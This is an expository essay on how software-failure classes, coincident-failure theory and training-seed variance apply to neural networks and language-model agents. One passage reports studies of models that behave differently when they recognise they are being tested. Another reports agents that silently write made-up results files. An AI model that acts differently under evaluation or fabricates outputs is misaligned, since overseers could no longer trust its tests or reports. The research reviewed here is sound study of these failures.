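These percentages describe mistakes in the frameworks' code. In one typical aging-related bug, a TensorFlow process used more and more memory as it ran. The study included wrong results from networks only when the framework's code caused them, as happened when PaddlePaddle ran on several graphics processors. A network trained with TensorFlow may mistake vans for trucks even though TensorFlow carries out every calculation correctly. That mistake comes from the network's weights, so the percentages don't include it.

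The few papers from 2025 and 2026 that apply these classes to language models mostly study the software around a model. Cotroneo and Cukic (2026), in *Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems*, ran the same small language model in six server configurations for 36 hours each. Memory use rose in all six. In the three main configurations, it grew by 1.8 to 157 kilobytes an hour, or at most about 110 megabytes in 30 days, which users would hardly have noticed. *Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications* (2026) found similar growth in most of the LLM-written programs it tested, although some human-written programs aged just as much.

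Other researchers have devised their own categories. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) sorts 929 bugs in the software that runs language models, and *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (2026) sorts 409 bugs in software for building agents. *When Agents Fail* (2026) explains that no existing scheme suited its collection of agent bugs. None of these papers sorts a model's wrong answers into Bohrbugs and Mandelbugs, so the classification below extends that scheme.

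### Four failures of a language model

Suppose that the shop's agent again refunds 41.64 instead of 54.04.

**The agent makes the mistake on every attempt.** This failure behaves like a Bohrbug. The message and order records trigger it regardless of the sampling draw or server load, so a retry only wastes time. To fix this, the developer has to change the weights, or the shop has to change the agent's instructions.

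**It makes the mistake on some sampled attempts.** "Mandelbug" fits best, because the failure comes and goes under apparently identical conditions and a retry may succeed. But the trigger, the sampling draw, isn't particularly complex, and an engineer can record and replay it. Such variation is large enough to affect test results. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on programming tasks and found that a score based on a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the run.

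Many failures lie between these two cases. An agent might get one refund wrong in 5% of attempts and another in 95%. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, cites a programming agent that solved 33.2% of its tasks in one attempt and 49.5% within five fresh attempts. If every attempt at every task had had a 33.2% chance of success, the agent would have solved 86.7% within five. For many of the unsolved tasks, retrying evidently helped almost as little as it does against a Bohrbug.

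**It makes the mistake only under some server loads.** This fits the full definition of a Mandelbug, because the failure depends on the program's surroundings. The load can alter rounding errors in the network's arithmetic, and *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) traces unpredictable output to the way such errors spread and grow. Retrying at a quieter time or on another server may help. A tester who sends the same request to an idle machine may never see the failure.

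**The model behaves differently when it appears to be tested.** This is closest to a Heisenbug in Lindsay's sense, because investigating the failure makes it disappear. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to add type annotations to its Python code in tests but not in ordinary use. The effect also occurs without such training. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers edited models to strengthen or suppress signs that the models recognised a test. The models' behaviour shifted, but the size and direction depended on the model and the task. Some other studies have found smaller effects.

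In Lindsay's case, the programmer runs the same input and disturbs the machine. A tester of the shop's agent instead sends a different input, perhaps with an implausible customer name or a database of only three orders. If the agent always fails on realistic requests and always succeeds on artificial ones, it has a Bohrbug whose conditions include a realistic request. Repeating the test won't reveal the bug, so the tester needs inputs that the model can't distinguish from real ones.

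### No faulty line to remove

To fix a Bohrbug, programmers have to find the fault. In an ordinary refund program, they might find a line that subtracts the wrong amount. But the weights that produce a wrong answer in a neural network also help to produce correct ones. Developers can train the network further on refund cases, but this may change its behaviour on other requests, so they have to retest much more widely than after correcting one line.

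When an agent fails, people may disagree about which component to repair. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 255 bugs that appear only when a model gives a particular kind of response and the surrounding software, called the harness, handles it badly. In one case, an agent passed a task and the conversation history to a second agent. The second agent's model did not follow the instruction to do the task itself and instead started further agents, which did the same. Users often want developers to add safeguards to the harness, while developers may blame the model, and changing either one could prevent the failure.

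### A fixed seed changes the class

Suppose the agent gets a particular refund wrong in three of ten attempts, each with a new sampling draw. If the shop then uses the same sampling seed every time, and the server conditions stay the same, the agent will get this refund either right every time or wrong every time. If it's wrong every time, an apparent Mandelbug has become a repeatable failure, although the weights haven't changed.

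A fixed seed lets an engineer reproduce and study the failure, but it also stops the usual remedies from working. A retry with the same seed repeats the mistake, and so does a replica with the same weights, seed and conditions, like Gray's two processors in lockstep. The shop has to change the seed to benefit from another attempt.

In ordinary software, a failure's class depends mostly on the fault, but when a model samples its answers, the class also depends on a setting that the operator can change at any time. Anyone who reports that a model's failure "goes away on retry" therefore needs to specify what the retry changed.

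### Failures that nobody detects

Gray's spooler retried an operation because a process had detected a fault and stopped. A language model has no comparable built-in check on its answers. The agent that refunds 41.64 will probably confirm the amount without reporting an error, so nothing will prompt the shop's software or staff to retry.

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, calls this behaviour "fail-plausible" and documents 22 incidents in a personal-assistant system over eight weeks. In one, the text of an error page got into the stored data, and a language model turned it into an industry analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that never happened. A person reading the output found about 70% of the silent failures, while automated tests and health checks mostly reported no problem. This was a single system, and Wu selected incidents that had gone unnoticed for a time, but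 larger collections show the same problem. Chen and colleagues classed 108 of their 255 bugs as silent errors, the largest group. In the multi-agent systems that *MAESTRO* (2026) examined, about 75% of failures were silent.

Even when the software reports an error, an agent may respond badly. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes programming tasks in which a data service permanently refused access, so no retry could work. Two models still averaged 7.7 and 3.8 requests, and in 33% and 50% of runs they wrote a results file whose contents they must have made up. When an added software layer changed how the error reached them, they made one request and reported the problem in all 12 runs. Each model had only six tasks per condition, so the percentages are rough.

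### Undoing the first attempt

A retry can also do harm if the first attempt has already changed something. If the agent refunds 41.64 and a second attempt refunds 54.04, the customer receives both. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a payment that succeeds but whose confirmation is lost, so the agent assumes the payment failed and pays again.

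Gray's answer was the transaction, a group of operations that either all take effect or none do. When a process failed, the system undid its unfinished transactions and restarted them from the original messages. The system used message numbers to recognise duplicates. Modern systems can similarly attach a unique key to each payment request so that the server carries it out only once. According to *Verified Tool Calls*, agent designers haven't yet adopted such methods systematically.

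The text that an agent continues also contains a record of its first attempt, which Yang argues makes later attempts worse. One programming agent solved 76.1% of its tasks at the first attempt and 81.2% within three consecutive attempts, whereas three independent attempts would have solved 98.6%. Yang's mathematical model matches these figures almost exactly, but Yang calculated the success rate of later attempts from the 81.2%, so the match is little evidence for the model. The agent that started afresh each time fell even further short of the rate expected from independent attempts. Differences in difficulty between tasks could therefore explain the gap even if the record does no harm.

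Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested the effect of the record more directly. They stopped agents that had saved a wrong value partway through a task and let another model continue from the same point. With the original record, the new model got 50% of the next few values right. When the researchers rewrote the record to show the agent saving the correct value, but left the saved value wrong, the new model got 44% right. When they kept the original record and added a truthful note about the mistake, it got 66% right, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length.

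## Programs drawn at random: the theory of coincident failures from 1985

A second copy of a program repeats the first copy's mistakes when it receives the same input under the same conditions, but a program written by somebody else might not. N-version programming, which dates from the 1970s, is based on this idea. Several teams write programs to one specification without talking to each other, all the programs run on every input, and the system uses the majority answer.

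If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both fail on only one input in a million. Showing directly, with 95% confidence, that the joint failure rate is no higher than one in a million takes about 3 million failure-free tests, a thousand times as many as showing that one program's rate is no higher than one in 1,000. If programs really did fail independently, we could therefore establish the lower rate with far fewer tests by testing each program separately.

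### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to check simulated radar points against 15 mostly geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, which differed from program to program because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

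The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random tests and compared their outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests.

Let p₁ to p₂₇ be the programs' individual failure rates. If the programs failed independently, the probability that none fails on a given test would be P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇), and a similar formula would give P₁, the probability that exactly one fails. Two or more would then fail with probability 1 − P₀ − P₁, which comes to 127 tests in a million, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Two or more programs actually failed together on 1,255 tests, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction. At least three failed on 704 tests, and eight failed on two tests.

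About half of the faults involved more than one program, and students at different universities made the same mistakes. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot about 180 degrees. As a result, one program failed 231 tests and another failed 37, all of which the first program also failed. Knight and Leveson attributed the mistake to a poor understanding of geometry and found no fault with the specification.

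A majority vote of three programs was still much more reliable, on average, than a single program. The published counts imply that a single program failed on 702 tests on average, while the vote failed on about 37. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one. Littlewood and colleagues warn that these are averages, and that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

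The programs were short, and students wrote them all for a single problem. The experiment still refutes independence as a general assumption, but the size of the excess could differ for longer programs, other programmers or other problems.

### The difficulty function

A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had given a reason to expect such a result even from teams that never communicate. They treated the program itself as a random draw, since nobody knows exactly which program a team will write before it starts work. Hiring a team amounts to drawing one program from all those that programmers might write for the specification, some of them more likely than others. In F(x, w, s, e), the program takes the place of the weights w, so both x and w are now uncertain.

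The difficulty function, D(x), is the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. If 1,000 teams wrote a refund program and 100 of the programs mishandled a certain order, the difficulty of that order would be about 0.1. The probability that two programs fail together follows from D(x) in three steps.

1. Fix an input x. Two teams working separately make two independent draws, so both programs fail on x with probability D(x)².
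2. The next input is also uncertain, so average over the demand profile. One program fails with probability E[D], and both fail with probability E[D²].
3. The variance of D is defined as Var(D) = E[D²] − (E[D])². Rearranging gives

E[D²] = (E[D])² + Var(D).

The first term on the right is the prediction from independence. The second measures how much difficulty varies between inputs, and it is never negative. It is zero only if every input that can occur is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee considered unlikely in most applications.

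Suppose 90% of inputs have difficulty 0 and 10% have difficulty 0.1. One program fails with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and two programs fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001. If their failures were independent, the probability of failing together would be 0.01² = 0.0001, a tenth as large. The difference, 0.0009, is the variance of the difficulty.

The teams haven't influenced each other. But when one program fails, the input must be among the difficult 10% of inputs, and on those the other program fails 10% of the time, compared with 1% across all inputs.

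Programs that fail equally often on average can thus differ greatly in how much a second or third one helps.

| Difficulty of the inputs | One program fails | Two fail together | Majority of three fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 on every input | 1% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 0.1 on 10% of inputs, otherwise 0 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.28% |
| 0.8 on 1.25% of inputs, otherwise 0 | 1% | 0.8% | 1.12% |
| 1 on 1% of inputs, otherwise 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

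If the difficult inputs have a difficulty of 0.8, voting makes the system worse, because most of the programs are usually wrong on those inputs. As the number of programs grows, a majority vote gets nearly every input with a difficulty below 0.5 right and nearly every input above 0.5 wrong. The inputs above 0.5 therefore put a lower limit on the system's failure rate, however many programs are added.

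Even when voting works well, it can take many more programs than it would if they failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population in which the average program fails on 0.02% of inputs and no input has a difficulty above 0.1. A designer would need 17 programs to get below one failure in a billion, while the independence formula gives five.

The equation describes the average over all pairs of programs that the teams might have produced. Two particular programs may have no failing input in common, so anyone who wants to know about a specific pair has to test it.

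### Different development methods

Managers can deliberately make the teams work differently, for instance by giving them different programming languages or testing procedures. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to this case. Method A has its own difficulty function, D_A, and method B has another, D_B. One program from each method fail together with probability

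E[D_A · D_B] = E[D_A] · E[D_B] + Cov(D_A, D_B).

The covariance is positive if inputs that are difficult under method A also tend to be difficult under method B. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, and the pair then fails together less often than it would if their failures were independent.

Suppose that each method has difficulty 0.1 on a tenth of all inputs and 0 elsewhere. If the same inputs are difficult for both methods, the programs fail together 0.1% of the time, as before. If half of the difficult inputs coincide, the programs fail together 0.05% of the time, and if none do, the programs never fail together. The rate equals the independent figure of 0.01% when a tenth of each method's difficult inputs are also difficult for the other, and falls below it only when the overlap is smaller.

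Littlewood and colleagues report that the correlation was positive in the data from the anti-missile experiment and negative in another experiment, which used programs with planted errors, though they consider the second case rather contrived. They also point out that if method B produces much less reliable programs than method A, a pair from A and B can fail together more often than two programs from A.

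### Measuring difficulty

In 2004, researchers estimated a difficulty function from more than 6,000 programs written to a single specification by recording the inputs on which each program failed and combining the records. Some programs failed on exactly the same inputs, usually because their programmers had made the same mistake. Even so, the difficulty function was fairly flat, and a second program helped nearly as much as it would if programs failed independently. The specification was relatively simple, so programs for harder problems may behave differently.

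*The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (van der Meulen, 2008) used a much larger collection of 2.5 million programs that people around the world had submitted to a programming competition website. Unreliable programs failed almost independently of each other. For reliable programs, using a pair reduced undetected failures about a hundredfold on average, whereas two independent programs that each failed once in 10,000 inputs would have achieved a 10,000-fold reduction.

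Van der Meulen and Revilla (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, found only a small benefit from using different programming languages across 89,402 programs for 60 specifications. A programmer who misunderstands a problem will probably misunderstand it in any language.

### Programs written by AI coding agents

Language models have made it easy to produce many programs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the anti-missile experiment with AI agents in place of students. Each of 23 combinations of agent software and language model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those made no mistakes in a million further tests.

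Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many shared one mistake. The specification required them to check whether a circle of a given size could contain three points, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points are almost in a line, that circle is far larger than it needs to be to contain them.

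On average, a single program failed on 387 tests and a majority vote of three programs failed on 131. Ron and colleagues take this as strong evidence that voting is useful. However, one program caused 10,469 of the roughly 18,600 failures, and without it the single-program average would have been about 173. Much of the benefit therefore came from outvoting one bad program. Voting could not remove mistakes that most of the voters shared, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 tests.

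### A training run as a random draw

The derivation applies whether or not a person wrote the program, so it also covers neural networks, where training with a new seed is the random draw. Once the developer has chosen the data, architecture and training settings, the seed determines the weights w. D(x) becomes the share of seeds that produce a network that fails on x. Two networks trained with independently chosen seeds both fail on x with probability D(x)², and the remaining steps are unchanged. An image classifier is the simplest case because it does not sample its output.

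A grid can record the failures of many trained networks, with one row for each network, one column for each image, a 1 wherever a network mislabels an image and a 0 elsewhere. The average of a column is the difficulty of that image, and the average of a row is that network's probability of failure on demand, if the images are representative. The column averages and the row averages have the same mean, which is the overall failure rate. Littlewood and Miller describe this symmetry between choosing inputs and choosing programs as a precise duality.

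The model assumes that programs are drawn independently. Training seeds fit this assumption better than programming teams do, because a developer can ensure that the seeds are independent, while teams might share advice without telling anyone.

But networks that differ only in their seed have more in common than programs from separate teams, which can at least choose different algorithms. The networks share an architecture and learn from the same examples, including any wrong labels. If the data contains almost no night scenes, every network trains on almost none. A new seed is another draw from the same method. To get a different method in Littlewood and Miller's sense, the developer has to change, for example, the data or the architecture.

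The difficulty function, D(x), is also much easier to measure for neural networks. Littlewood and colleagues thought anyone was unlikely to be able to estimate it for a new software project, because that would take many independently developed programs. A developer can train a small classifier 100 times, but this is still impractical for the largest language models because a single training run takes so long.

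Suppose the developer tests 100 classifiers on 10,000 images. No network fails on 9,500 of the images, ten networks fail on each of another 400, and 90 networks fail on each of the last 100. The average error rate is 1.3%. If k of n networks fail on an image, the share of pairs in which both fail is

k(k − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

Averaged over all the images, the chance that two networks are both wrong is 0.85%, which is 50 times the 0.017% expected if they failed independently. When one network is wrong, another is also wrong 65% of the time. A vote of all 100 networks would remove the errors on the 400 images but still get the other 100 images wrong, leaving an error rate of 1%. These numbers are invented, but researchers have also compared real networks that differ only in their training seed.

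### The same errors in different language models

Language models from different companies differ in more than their seeds, so the formula for different methods suits them better. In principle, their failures could overlap very little.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two wrong answers matched.

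| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same basic architecture. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for these factors. Kim and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), using a measure that adjusts for accuracy and accounts for the probabilities models assign to each answer.

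The percentages in the table apply only to cases where both models failed, whereas the covariance depends on how often both fail. Both matter for a vote. Models that give the same wrong answer can form a majority, but models that fail on the same question with different wrong answers may still be outvoted, or at least visibly disagree.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models in its sample got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. Even if every model had been wrong 70% of the time, independent failures would produce about 0.02 such questions on average. Some of the 160 may have an incorrect answer key. The others have a difficulty close to 1, at least for models of that period.

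More recent models still make the same mistakes as each other. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed on a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. That gap alone doesn't prove that the models share errors, because weak models also voted. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so on about 14% of them the vote was wrong even though some model gave the correct answer. In Eckhardt and Lee's theory, these inputs limit what voting can achieve, because the typical voter is wrong on them more often than right.

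Shared errors also matter when one model grades another. If the grader would have made the same mistake, it marks a wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that graders overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the grader's own company. Developers who use a second model to check a customer-service agent's refunds could miss errors for the same reason.

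The researchers also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. With independent random rankings, the figure would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some of this agreement may be justified, since all the firms used the same job description and some applicants were poorly suited to the job. But if one model wrongly rejects an applicant, the next firm is less likely to reach a different verdict than one would expect from the number of available models.

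## Training the same network again: experiments with seeds from 2017

In the theory of coincident failures, training a network with a new seed means drawing one program from all those that the same data, architecture and training settings could produce. A computer can repeat a small training run thousands of times. Summers and Dinneen note in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) that researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from the results of its own actions, had identified differences between runs as a serious obstacle in 2017 and 2018. Large experiments with image classifiers and language models followed.

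### What differs between two runs

*Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (Pham, Qian and colleagues, 2020) lists what can differ between two runs of the same training recipe.

- Random initial weights.
- Data order. It usually changes with every pass through the data.
- Augmentation. The software randomly crops, flips or distorts training images to make them more varied.
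- Dropout of random parts of the network.
- Hardware arithmetic. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel and round after each addition, so the total depends slightly on which numbers they add first. The software may also time several methods for the same calculation and keep the fastest, which can differ between runs.

A fixed training seed repeats everything on this list except the hardware arithmetic, so two runs with the same seed can still end with different weights. Engineers can restrict the software to repeatable calculations, but training then takes longer. In *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured increases of 1% to 111% in training time for ten common networks on an older graphics processor. A test network with unusually large filters took about seven and a half times as long. In a survey by Pham and colleagues, 84% of 901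 researchers and practitioners were unaware or unsure that software and hardware could cause differences between runs with the same seed.

Summers and Dinneen tested whether random initial weights are the most important item on the list. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten categories, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. For each row of the table below, they trained 100 copies of a classifier, varying only the sources of randomness listed in that row.

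| What varied | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Test images on which two networks disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Hardware arithmetic | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One initial weight, by the smallest possible amount | 0.21 | 10.6% |

Each source alone produced about as much variation as all of them together.

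### How a tiny difference grows

For the last row of the table, Summers and Dinneen changed one weight to the next number the computer could represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. Each training step uses the current weights to calculate how to adjust them, so slightly different weights lead to slightly different adjustments, and the next step starts from weights that are a little further apart.

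In one pair of runs, the accuracies after one pass through the data were 25.74% and 25.56%. After three passes they were 41.27% and 30.85%. When training ended after 500 passes, both networks had about 90% accuracy, but they had settled on different solutions and made different mistakes.

This explains why the effects of the sources don't add together. Changing even one weight starts the same growth, so removing one source of randomness does little to reduce disagreement while another remains. Zhuang and colleagues found this on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, where two networks disagreed on 14.7% of the images when only the hardware arithmetic varied and on 14.9% when only the seeded sources did.

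How much a change in the starting weights grows during training depends on the kind of network. A linear model, which has no hidden layers between input and output, has a single best solution. When Summers and Dinneen changed one weight in such models, none of the final predictions changed. Adding a single hidden layer brought the instability back.

The effect of a tiny change in the initial weights depends on the length of training. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, multiplied a single initial weight by 1.001. After 128 passes through the training data, the altered network's predictions differed from the original's on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks trained with different seeds. In short runs, the altered network's predictions differed less from the original's than those of a network with a different seed did.

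### Failed runs and lucky seeds

Pham and colleagues trained LeNet5, a small network for reading handwritten digits, 16 times with identical settings. The accuracies ranged from 8.6% to 99.0%. Four of the runs failed, with accuracies below 20%; guessing among ten digits gives about 10%. Excluding such failures, the widest range for any network they tested was 10.8 points, from 87.8% to 98.6%.

They also trained a larger image classifier 16 times with every seed fixed, so that only software and hardware effects remained. Its accuracy ranged from 77.3% to 80.2% overall, and from 38.1% to 90.5% on pictures of camels. The camel range is less dramatic than it looks, because camels were the most variable of 100 categories and the test may have included very few of them. The two percentages correspond to 8 and 19 correct answers out of 21.

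A developer will notice a run with 8.6% accuracy and start again, but smaller differences between runs are harder to interpret. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained a small CIFAR-10 classifier with 10,000 seeds, for 30 seconds each. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. A bell curve with this standard deviation would produce nearly the same extremes in 10,000 draws, although Picard calls such extremes "black swans".

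On ImageNet, 50 seeds gave accuracies about half a point apart. That probably understates the variation, because all the runs started from the same pretrained weights. Picard was mainly concerned about research practice, because a gain of half a point on ImageNet can be enough to get a paper published, and researchers who repeatedly adjust and retest a method are in effect also searching for a lucky seed. Pham and colleagues found that only about a fifth of the 225 papers they checked used repeated runs to measure this variation.

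### Whether a lucky network is really better

Picard concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. Jordan tested this by training 240,000 networks on CIFAR-10, 60,000 for each of four training lengths. The networks trained longest averaged 94.42% accuracy, and some seeds exceeded 95%.

Jordan split the 10,000 test images in half. A network that is really better should do well on both halves. After the longest training, the best quarter of networks on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points, and the single best network on one half was no better than average on the other. Choosing the best of many seeds by test score would therefore have gained almost nothing on new images.

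These networks' errors on different images are nearly independent. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 0.362 × 0.607 = 21.97% of networks would get both right. The actual share was 21.83%. Of the roughly 50 million possible pairs of test images, only five differed from the prediction by more than two percentage points.

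The independence Jordan describes is between different inputs for the same network, whereas Knight and Leveson used their 27 programs to refute independence between different programs on the same input. If we already know how often networks in general fail on an image, knowing that a particular network got a different image wrong barely helps us predict whether it will fail on this one. Two networks can still fail together on difficult images far more often than expected by chance.

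Let εᵢ be the share of networks that get image i wrong, which is the difficulty function from the theory of coincident failures. If errors are independent, each network's result on image i is like a toss of a biased coin, and the variance of accuracy on a test of n images is

(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

For the longest training, this predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, while the actual figure was 0.149. Jordan proves that the excess, multiplied by n/(n − 1), is an unbiased estimate of the variance in true accuracy, meaning accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images:

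√(0.149² − 0.145²) ≈ 0.03 points.

On a million new images, a network one standard deviation better than average would make about 300 fewer mistakes out of some 56,000.

Jordan also shows why test scores vary even when all the networks are equally good. Of the images that 30% of networks label as cats, about 30% usually are cats. Jiang and colleagues discovered this property, called class-wise calibration, in 2021. In a two-category task, it implies that the variance of test accuracy is about the error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test images. An error rate of 5% on 10,000 images gives a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points.

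By the same property, two networks should disagree about as often as a single network is wrong. This holds well for Summers and Dinneen's CIFAR-10 networks, which were wrong 10.0% of the time and disagreed 10.7% of the time. Their ImageNet networks were wrong 28.1% of the time but disagreed only 20.7% of the time, so their calibration is only approximate.

Jordan's conclusion has limits, most of which he states himself.

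- Training has to be long enough. After only four passes through the data, the standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.52 points.
- Some training is unstable. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, a language model from 2018, 1,000 times each. (Fine-tuning means training an existing network further on a particular task.) The standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one, so trying several seeds does help with the larger model.
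- The new images have to resemble the training images. In 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, the standard deviation was 0.034 points for ordinary photographs and 0.257 for sketches of the same kinds of objects. Jordan doesn't know why unfamiliar images increase it.

### Equal scores and different rules

Unfamiliar inputs can have a far larger effect than in Jordan's sketches. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the smaller BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small final layer.

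On ordinary test sentences, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They also agreed on most individual items. Of the 9,815 test items, all the networks got the same 6,526 right and the same 526 wrong.

The researchers then tried sentences designed to catch a shortcut. A network might label one sentence as following from another whenever the other contains all its words. That rule often works, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Guessing would give 50% accuracy on such swaps, but the networks' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, which the ordinary test had not revealed.

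Later work suggests that the networks had learned two strategies. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes one group that made some use of grammar and another that treated a sentence much like an unordered collection of words. The two groups occupy separate "basins", regions of good solutions with worse ones between them.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem "underspecification" in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training recipe is underspecified if it can produce many networks that perform about equally well on data like the training data but behave differently on other data. The choice among these networks is more or less arbitrary.

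Underspecification differs from a conflict built into the data. Doctors sometimes draw ink marks around suspicious skin lesions. A classifier trained on such photographs can improve its score by looking for ink, so retraining it will probably produce the same defect. With underspecification, the shortcut scores no higher on the data than a better rule does, and which one a network learns can depend on the seed.

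To look for underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with different seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier that had already been trained on far more images. They tested both groups on altered photographs and on ObjectNet, a collection of images of familiar objects in unusual settings.

| Test images | ResNet-50: average accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: average accuracy (standard deviation) |
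|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Accuracy on pixelated images had a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so the best and worst of 50 networks would typically be about 11 points apart. A network's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of how well it would do on altered ones.

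The same team examined ten networks that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina and differ only in their random start at the fine-tuning stage. The networks performed similarly on images from familiar types of camera, but their results varied more on a type of camera absent from the training data. According to a statistical test, the extra variation was probably not due to the smaller number of images from that type of camera.

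The evidence for skin conditions is weaker. Ten networks varied more in accuracy on some skin types than overall, but the researchers found that small samples could explain most of this extra variation. For one skin type, the difference seemed more systematic (p = 0.03). The researchers had checked four types, and they call the result exploratory.

### Stable averages and unstable groups

Zhuang and colleagues measured how much results on subsets of ordinary test data varied between training runs. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, accuracy on a single category varied up to 23 times as much as overall accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it varied up to four times as much. They also trained networks on photographs of celebrities and compared groups by age and sex. Accuracy for older people varied 3.3 times as much as overall accuracy. For men, the rate at which networks missed a feature that was present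 varied 4.6 times as much as the overall rate. Men with that feature made up only 0.8% of the training photographs.

Accuracy on smaller groups of images varies more by chance alone. If errors are independent and all categories are equally difficult, accuracy on a tenth of the images should vary √10 ≈ 3.2 times as much as accuracy on all of them, and accuracy on a hundredth should vary ten times as much. The ratio of four for CIFAR-10 is therefore close to what chance would produce. The ratio of 23 is well above ten, but it is the highest of 100 categories that differ in difficulty, and each estimate came from only ten networks. Without a correction like Jordan's, it's unclear how much of the variation would remain on new images.

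Even so, Jordan's result is compatible with large differences between networks on small groups of images. For example, pickups with camper bodies might make up 0.5% of a road camera classifier's images, and its failure rate on them might have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points between training runs. These vehicles would then contribute only 0.005 × 6 = 0.03 points to the standard deviation of the overall failure rate, about as much as Jordan found for all CIFAR-10 images together. If the camera moved to a campsite where such vehicles make up 20% of the traffic, the same differences would contribute 1.2 points.

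The findings are compatible because Jordan measured average accuracy under the profile that the networks trained on, while McCoy and D'Amour and their colleagues changed the profile so that inputs on which the networks differ became common. Jordan's results for sketches agree with theirs. Seed variance matters little to someone who cares only about average accuracy on familiar inputs, but it can matter a great deal when failures on rare inputs have serious consequences or the profile may shift.

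Heljakka, Trapp and colleagues (2022) add in *Representational Multiplicity Should Be Exposed, Not Eliminated* that networks with equal accuracy on a given test can still make different kinds of errors. They want developers to measure and report how much retrained versions disagree on each input.

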